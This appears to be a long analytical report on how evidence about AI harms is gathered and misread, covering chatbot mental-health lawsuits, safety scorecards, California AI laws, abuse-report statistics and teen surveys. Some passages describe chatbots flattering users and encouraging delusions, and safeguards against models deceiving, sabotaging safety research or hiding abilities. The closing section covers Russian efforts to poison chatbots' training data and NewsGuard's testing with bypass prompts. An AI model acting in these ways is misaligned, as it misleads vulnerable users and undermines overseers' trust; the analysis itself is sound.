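Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic. The effect depends on the base rate, in this case the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT. Nobody knows that rate, but a few invented values show how much depends on it:

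| Weekly rate of suicidal planning among similar non-users | What 0.15% among ChatGPT users would suggest |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | 400,000 more people at risk than expected |
| 0.15% | No difference |
| 0.20% | 400,000 fewer people at risk than expected |

The same problem applies to deaths. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it beforehand. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore as compatible with no effect as with a serious one. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, but nobody could detect that change by collecting cases. Nobody could detect a 1% reduction that way either, since people whom a chatbot has helped do not sue.

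Chatbot use is now so common that it will often coincide with mental illness. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, as many as 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The forensic psychiatrist gave a total for her cases, two out of about 30, but she could not say how many similar people had used chatbots without becoming delusional or violent.

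One patient's history shows how hard it is to isolate a cause. A healthcare professional who was short of sleep and taking ADHD medication spent two nights with a chatbot and came to believe that her dead brother was communicating with her. The delusions returned three months later, after another period of poor sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she had found much harder to manipulate. Both the chatbot and the lack of sleep may have contributed to each episode.

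### What would show whether chatbots raise the risk

A cohort study would provide much stronger evidence. Researchers would recruit people before they became ill, record how they used chatbots, and follow them for a year or more. They would compare users with non-users of the same age who had similar diagnoses, past suicide attempts, sleep and drug use. Recording when symptoms began is essential because illness can cause heavy use, as when someone who is becoming manic stays up all night talking to a chatbot.

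Suicide is rare enough that a study of whether ChatGPT raises the risk would have to be huge. At the worldwide rate, researchers would expect about nine deaths a year among 100,000 users. If ChatGPT doubled the risk, they might see 18 deaths among users and nine among the same number of non-users, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. Health records covering millions of people would help, as would studying a more common outcome, such as hospital admission.

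In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But everyone in the month-long study was supposed to use ChatGPT daily, so it had no non-users for comparison. The researchers also did not decide who would use it heavily, so lonely or distressed people may simply have talked to it more.

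OpenAI has an even better opportunity in its own product tests. In April 2025 it gave some users a new version of GPT-4o, called HH internally, and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Those given HH were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it flattered users too much, then withdrew it within days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet looking for psychological distress at the time of the HH test. If it assigns versions at random in such tests, as is usual, it can also compare how often each group shows signs of crisis. This would show whether a more flattering chatbot is more dangerous, though not whether people would be better off with no chatbot at all.

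### When clinical reports rely on the press

Psychiatrists began reviewing the dangers of chatbots before anyone had studied them systematically, so they relied heavily on journalists. *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ramos, lists harms ranging from suicide to eating disorders. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment.) Frances and Ramos searched news media as well as academic databases, and called their report "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored the harms systematically.

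About 25 of Frances and Ramos's first 36 references are to press articles, eight of them from the technology site Futurism. Several describe the same events, including three news stories about Garcia's lawsuit over one death. Frances and Ramos also retell Hill's story of a man whom ChatGPT convinced that he was living in a simulated reality, citing her article under both grandiose ideation and conspiracy theories. The man appeared again in the *Times* that November.

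Frances and Ramos were open about their sources, and collecting anecdotes is a reasonable way to start investigating a new danger. But a journalist who cites their report as clinical confirmation of the press stories would mostly be citing those same stories again. The report's conclusions are also much firmer than its evidence. It called for a new regulatory agency and compared chatbots with untested drugs, but it had no controlled trials to cite, which is the evidence regulators use to approve drugs.

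In January 2026, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the *Times* about their experiences, most of them negative. Their accounts added something new because the clinicians were describing their own patients. Becker's Behavioral Health then summarised the article for people who run mental health services, so clinicians' anecdotes reached other clinicians through a newspaper. Not all specialists have accepted the language of the coverage. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that most respondents rejected "AI psychosis" as a separate diagnosis but took the underlying concerns seriously.

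### Changes at OpenAI and Character.AI

Companies acted without waiting for cohort studies. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It introduced parental controls about a month later. Hayden Field, who interviewed Hill for The Verge, thought Hill's story about Adam had pressured the company into publishing the post and rushing out the controls. The timing is consistent with her view, but OpenAI's safety staff had been working on protections for vulnerable users since at least June, and the lawsuit, which appeared at the same time as the story, could also have prompted the response.

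Character.AI went further. It had promised new protections for minors when Garcia sued in October 2024, but Frances and Ramos complained the following summer that harmful role-play bots were still on the site. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, a costly step for a business built on such conversations. It faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry by the time of the announcement, so the decision can't be attributed to any single case. The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18.

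### California's companion-chatbot law

California adopted SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. Garcia had campaigned for the bill, which its sponsor introduced before Raine died, so it owes more to her son's case than to his. The law covers chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. Their operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
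- maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That makes smaller harms worth taking to court, whereas families otherwise sue mainly after a death or a severe breakdown.

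From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This will give outsiders a regular count that does not depend on reporters or lawyers. The count will not measure risk, because it could rise if more users are in crisis or if operators get better at noticing them.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI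 of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making ChatGPT flattering and humanlike to keep people using it.

The complaints also cover problems beyond those that families have described. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI agents are dangerous, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how the company tested the agents.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Its protections have improved since Raine died, but that does not answer the claim that it misled parents earlier.

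The states coordinated the eight suits they filed on one day, using the same lawyers and long identical passages. The number of suits shows how widely attorneys general support the case, but it adds little to the evidence because the suits don't come from eight separate investigations.

The states also have less to prove about causation than the families. Like Oregon, which sued in November, they can argue that OpenAI misled consumers, and they don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The Raines have to prove that it contributed to their son's death. A cohort study would help them only partly, because it could show that ChatGPT raises the average risk but not what it did to Adam.

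## Scorecards and broken-promise trackers for frontier developers

The families suing OpenAI can cite a death and a chat log. Watchdogs focused on catastrophic risks have no victims or transcripts to cite, so they judge frontier developers by what the companies publish and what outsiders know of their conduct. Some score many companies against one rubric, while others check whether a company has kept its own promises.

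Scorecards and broken-promise trackers both rely heavily on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many companies promised to publish one, and by late 2025 twelve had done so.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It produced the grades in five steps:

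1. FLI chose 37 indicators in six domains.
2. It selected nine companies, mainly by how capable their models were, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.
3. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, benchmark results and press investigations. They also sent each company 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers. Five of the nine replied.
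4. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F, each covering the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered.
5. FLI turned the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover, for example | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
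| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, major incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds, clear responsibility for risk | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling future systems | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblower protection | B |
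| Information sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, incident reports, lobbying | B+ |

Because the six domains count equally, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets much of its D+ for existential safety, even though publishing facts about a system doesn't make it any more controllable. The experts also found that no company had run a controlled trial to test whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm. Such a trial could settle the argument over whether chatbots help people plan attacks.

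### Why the grades moved

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in late 2024, covered six companies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the time that the purpose was not to shame anybody, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The second edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered seven.

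| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
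| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

A one-step change in letter grade can reflect a very small difference in score. FLI appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C, while a 2.30 would have earned a C+. FLI's text gives the grade as C+ in one place. OpenAI had a C+ in the December 2025 edition, so its score may have fallen by as little as 0.02 points since then.

Disclosure accounts for much of the larger changes in grades. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose in four of the six domains. One grade rose because Meta had tested its models more. The other three were for its safety framework, governance and information sharing, which depend mostly on what a company publishes. Its grade for current harms, the domain most directly concerned with how its products affected people, fell from D+ to D-.

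Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C to B- over the same year, although the company had retreated from a promise to pause development unilaterally if the risks grew too great. Under the new version, it would consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors did. The experts criticised the retreat but judged the framework the most detailed of any company's.

xAI's conduct and disclosure both got worse. The experts gave it an F for current harms, citing Grok's sexualised images, and it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the 2024 edition. FLI also added indicators for major incidents and military use to the current harms domain in 2026, so some of the falls in grades there may come from these additions.

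Reporters covered the same edition differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the largest companies' weakening of earlier commitments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with the grades, but cautioned that they do not certify how safely any model performs in use. That caution soon applied to OpenAI. It led the risk assessment domain in July 2026, the same month KQED reported on the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's own software had broken into the startup's systems. One breach doesn't prove that the experts ranked the companies wrongly, but a company can evidently rank first in risk assessment and still miss a serious risk.

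### Who gives the grades

FLI says it chose the experts for their knowledge and their lack of conflicts of interest. Several of them are also campaigners. David Krueger, a Montreal professor who founded the organisation Evitable, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" on FLI's web page for the July edition. Sneha Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel had publicly accused OpenAI five months earlier of not following its own safety plan.

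FLI also rewards companies for cooperating with it. One indicator is whether a company answered the survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. If the experts weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, those two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.14 points. That could carry a company over a grade boundary, but it could not explain the gap between the top three and everyone else, since Google DeepMind is almost 0.7 points ahead of Meta.

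Bias across all the grades is harder to check for. FLI publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the panel agreed or whether one or two strict graders pulled an average down. They therefore can't tell whether the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is meaningful.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, publishes much more of its reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual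 scores.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (the safeguards a company will use) and governance (who decides and who checks). Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 51%.

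The low scores reflect the rubric as much as the companies. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Semafor took a harsher view of an earlier round of the ratings in its 2025 headline, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*. When researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies in 2023 against 42 policies the British government had recommended, the best result was 82%. The researchers let readers enter their own scores in a spreadsheet and see how the totals changed.

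The same exercise works for weights. Google DeepMind scored 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 27% for treating them and 11% for governance. Its place among the twelve companies depends on which of these matters most:

| Weighting | Google DeepMind's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions equal, as published | 20% | 5th |
| Treatment counts double | 22% | 4th |
| Governance counts double | 18% | 7th |

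Google DeepMind's rank depends on what the reader values. A reader who thinks safeguards matter most would put it ahead of Meta, while one who thinks a good safeguard is worth little if nobody has the authority to insist on it would put the company behind Microsoft and Amazon. Doubling the weight of any one dimension still leaves Anthropic and OpenAI in the first two places, though they sometimes swap.

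A scorecard's choice of documents affects its results even more than its weights do. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because it assessed only the companies' frameworks, and Google's had more discretionary wording. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that also counted factors such as safety research, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

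SaferAI was partly grading its own work when it scored G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The framework may well be better as a result.

FLI and SaferAI agree on the two leading companies, but their assessments aren't fully independent. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for one domain, and used AI Lab Watch's list of research for another. Although the graders were different people, they often read the same material.

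### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Broken-promise trackers don't need to weight different criteria, because they only record whether a company did what it promised. At the Seoul summit, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes the two commitments at issue in a 2025 dispute. Under commitment I, companies would assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they would explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing the risks.

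PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, also gives a timeline:

- On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone, free of charge, and labelled it experimental. It published nothing about safety testing.
- On 3 April, a Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card, the document describing how a company built and tested a model, because the release was experimental.
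- On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported the omission as an apparent breach of Google's promises. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.
- On 16 April, Google published a short model card that did not mention outside testing.
- On 28 April, it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by PauseAI's British branch, whose volunteers had emailed MPs asking for signatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories, who had no power to compel an answer, asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports,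 and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that Google's models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". That answered the question Google had avoided in April, but the spokesperson didn't say when the institute had done its testing. *Time* found that the institute had not had access to the model before its release.

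The case against Google is stronger on commitment VIII than on commitment I. A spokesperson said in April that Google had tested the model internally before release, which may satisfy commitment I, since the words "as appropriate" let the company decide whether to use outside evaluators. PauseAI concedes this in its background document, accusing Google of violating only "the spirit" of that commitment. Commitment VIII is clearer, and Google went five months without saying whether a government had been involved. But the promise, as PauseAI quotes it, has no deadline, so Google could describe its August statement as late compliance. The politicians made none of these distinctions in their letter. They also wrote that the model card came a month after the release, although by PauseAI's own dates it came after 22 days.

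When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK institute early access, and it named several other outside testers. This came close to meeting part of the politicians' request. The letter may have helped, but the earlier press coverage and upcoming binding rules in Europe and California gave Google the same incentive.

Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch had caught xAI violating a safety policy it had published only weeks before.

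### The Midas Project and The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit that OpenAI has served with a subpoena, specialises in this kind of tracking. In June 2025 it published "The OpenAI Files" with the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group. The website collects documents, press reports and former employees' statements about OpenAI's restructuring, the integrity of its chief executive, its record on safety and transparency, and its leaders' conflicts of interest. Much of it compares OpenAI's early promises, such as a cap on investors' profits, with later plans to abandon them.

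Most of this material was already public, so readers can trace a claim to its source, which they can't do with an unnamed insider. But groups that wanted regulators to scrutinise the restructuring assembled the collection to make their case. Several of its sources also describe the same few events, so a count of the documents would overstate how much separate evidence there is.

### Did OpenAI break California's law?

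In February 2026 the Midas Project made a more specific accusation, with legal consequences. SB 53, the California law that also protects some whistleblowers, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published safety commitment can now be illegal. The law prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, set out both sides. The Midas Project argued as follows:

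1. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for any model with "high" cybersecurity risk, to keep the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.
2. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, the first model it had placed there.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place at release.
4. It therefore broke its own framework, and with it the law.

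OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and disputed the first step. It said the framework requires the safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

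The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because OpenAI admits it has no definitive test of autonomy and because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing long tasks unaided. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

OpenAI's timing is the weakest part of its defence. The law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release, as Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out. But a court that found the wording unclear might hesitate to fine a company for choosing the reading that suited it. OpenAI also says it put the model in the high category as a precaution, so a finding against it could encourage other developers to label their models less cautiously.

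The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its later actions against OpenAI had a different origin. In late September, the state demanded records from the company as part of a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News also covered the lawsuit in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

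By early December the state had apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The breach makes the safeguards in question look less theoretical than they did in February. It doesn't prove the Midas Project right, because it happened during testing and the accusation was about OpenAI's obligations to the public at release.

### Promises on paper

Raters can only give companies credit for what they disclose. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate one that promises a lot but doesn't follow through. FLI likewise has to assume that official reports are truthful. Leaks, such as those about OpenAI's shortened safety testing, fill a few of the gaps.

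The rubrics and the law also give companies opposing incentives. SaferAI gives more points for precise commitments than vague ones, but under SB 53 a precise commitment is easier to break, and the breach is easier to prove. A company's lawyers may therefore reasonably prefer a vague commitment, even if it lowers the company's score. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity.

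The main strength of the method is that anyone could discover this by comparing the two versions. Unlike a chatbot, an old framework stays the same, and archived copies are easy to find. But the method can't settle disputes over interpretation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, everyone involved could read the same text and they still disagreed about what it required. Rechecking the text also can't establish what OpenAI did internally. That would take an independent audit or a state subpoena.

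### Who uses the scores

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the latest survey from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Their answers give outsiders information they would not otherwise have. FLI also tells each company how to raise its grade. Meta's more detailed framework is the kind of change FLI recommends, but Meta also had legal deadlines to meet.

SaferAI hopes to reach investors, among other readers, because a weak framework may signal risks to a company's value. Clear examples of investors acting on a score are hard to find.

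Legislators have used companies' promises more than their grades. The British politicians cited the text of the Seoul commitments, and California turned companies' own frameworks into obligations. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also tied the request to the company's own failures. Those failures had given OpenAI a more pressing reason to change its position than its C grade in FLI's index.

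## Surveys, hotline counts and percentages that officials repeat

Legislators repeat simple numbers but seldom cite watchdogs' grades. Three figures spread widely in 2025: the share of teenagers who had used AI companions, the number of AI-related reports to an American child protection hotline, and the rate at which chatbots repeated Russian propaganda. Many people who quoted these figures didn't say what had been counted.

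### Teenagers and AI companions

In July 2025 Common Sense Media published a survey headlined *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025); the exact figure was 72%. The group surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 3 percentage points, so chance is not the main problem with the figure.

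The survey in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The full explanation gave examples of what people do with them, such as chatting about their day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters. It listed Character.AI and Replika, and included a note that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions.

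A teenager who had once asked ChatGPT for advice about a quarrel could therefore truthfully answer yes, and so could one who talked to a Replika character every night. Frequency figures help to tell them apart. The California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* says that 13% used companions daily and 21% a few times a week. In all, 52% used them at least a few times a month, which leaves 20% who had tried one but used it less often or had stopped.

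Common Sense called companions "mainstream teen behavior". Half of teenagers used them every month, so the description is fair as long as the definition includes ChatGPT. James Steyer, the group's founder, went further and described a generation replacing human connection, but a count of who has used a companion cannot show that. Education Week (2025) reported that about a third of teenagers who had used companions did so for social interaction, and more than one in ten for mental health advice or emotional support.

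In an autumn 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on technology, found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind. Common Sense's figure for companions alone was higher. Companion use can hardly be more common than chatbot use, so teenagers in the two surveys must have understood the questions differently. The surveys are closer on a narrower question. Pew found that 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and Common Sense's result works out at something over 7% of all teenagers.

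The broad definition also matters for policy. Common Sense Media was backing a bill to ban AI companions for minors when it released the survey, and a month later ten senators cited the survey in their letter to Meta. A legislator deciding whether to ban apps like Replika needs to know how many teenagers use those apps, but the 72% also includes teenagers who confide in ChatGPT.

The figure was accurate under its own definition, which included ChatGPT, so nobody had to retract it. Axios explained the definition on the day of the release, but anyone who saw only the headline would not have known about it. In a newer survey, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 used AI and nearly a quarter used it daily. That survey covers AI of every kind and a younger group, so it doesn't settle how common companions are either.

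### A flood of reports from Amazon

The hotline figure was much further off. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which Congress established, runs the CyberTipline, where technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material. Since October 2023, the reporting form has let companies mark a report as involving generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024.

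In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported in a headline that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". It gave a count of 485,000 reports for the first half of that year. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and OpenAI, the second-largest source, had sent 75,000.

The count was right, but the headline misdescribed what was counted. Companies ticked the same box on the reporting form for a newly generated image, a text prompt asking for one, an old photograph that a user had uploaded to a chatbot, or abuse images they had found in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, describes what followed in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She had already interviewed companies and NCMEC about the form, so she suspected that 380,000 reports did not represent 380,000 generated images. But neither the *Times* nor NCMEC explained what the reports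 covered. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate".

The *Times* printed a correction the next day. According to Techdirt, the paper clarified that the total included attempts to create material as well as finished images. The corrected description was still wrong about most of the reports.

Two Bloomberg reporters found the explanation six months later, in January 2026. Amazon had been checking the data it collected to train its AI models against a database of known abuse images and reporting the matches. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports from early 2025 therefore did not involve newly generated images.

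That correction soon had to be corrected too. Almost all the files Amazon had flagged in its training data, which at first appeared to include hundreds of thousands of photographs of real victims, were false alarms. The company had set its scanner to accept very loose matches, and its staff found the errors when they later checked the files. Amazon now puts the number of reports from its training data in 2025 at 1,098,047. It verified 4,376 of them, or 0.4%, and retracted the rest.

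The figure of 4,376 is Amazon's own count. The company gave NCMEC the web addresses of the verified images, so the hotline can check those. It would have had trouble checking the retracted ones, because the original reports included neither the files nor their digital fingerprints.

### What remains without Amazon

At the end of March 2026, NCMEC published its own breakdown for all of 2025 in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The total was more than 1.5 million.

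| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to say what kind | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded picture and a prompt | more than 30,000 |
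| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | more than 3,000 |

Without Amazon about 400,000 reports remain, although the other categories add up to only about 330,000.

The remaining 400,000 reports are about six times the total for 2024, and that earlier total may itself have included reports from Amazon. This makes it hard to accept Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material, even though the head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Some of the increase could reflect companies ticking the box more often. The figures can't show how much the number of generated images grew, but they don't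 show that it stayed flat.

Companies also leave the box unchecked in many real cases. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, of which companies had flagged just over 11,000. Over a million reports marked "AI-related" on the same form contained no known AI-generated images.

NCMEC and Amazon blame each other. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned the hotline in 2024 that Amazon would not have enough information to make its reports useful. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false alarms only about a week before Bloomberg's story. It said it was redesigning its reporting system over several years, but that the quality of reports would still depend on the information companies chose to give. The two had ample opportunity to talk, as Amazon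 has a seat on NCMEC's board and its AI division's reports had risen from about 84 a day to more than 2,000.

This correction is easier to find than most because NCMEC states Amazon's share directly below the 1.5 million figure on its own page. But NCMEC still gives 1.5 million as the year's total, even though Amazon has withdrawn nearly 1.1 million of the reports. For the six months before Bloomberg's story, legislators who wanted to know how fast the problem was growing had only incorrect information.

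### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

Britain's equivalent hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, has analysts look at material before counting it. In 2023 they studied a single dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. They examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Reporting all 20,254 as abuse material would have overstated the confirmed total almost sevenfold.

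The foundation's figures have also influenced legislation. In November 2025 the British government announced that it would change the law to let approved organisations test whether AI models can produce abuse images. Testers could not do this without legal risk, because creating such an image was a crime even during testing. The government cited the foundation's count of 426 confirmed reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

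Those numbers are far smaller than NCMEC's, but they are direct counts, unlike CCDH's estimates for Grok, and an analyst confirmed every item counted. But the foundation's analysts search for material as well as responding to tips, so the total depends partly on where they look and how many hours they have. A doubling is therefore good evidence that they are finding more material, but weaker evidence that twice as much exists.

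### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network, which has no connection with the old Soviet newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but almost nobody reads them. One of its English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, therefore suggested in February 2025 that the articles were intended for AI systems. If the network published enough, developers might include its articles in the text they use to train models, or chatbots might find them when searching the web. The nonprofit called this "LLM grooming", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

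A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said the tactic was working. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The news site Axios published the story first, in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

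To get that figure, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to every chatbot in three ways:

- as an innocent user, who asks whether the claim is true
- as a user who assumes it is true and wants details
- as a "malign actor", who is trying to produce disinformation and may use tricks to get past the safeguards.

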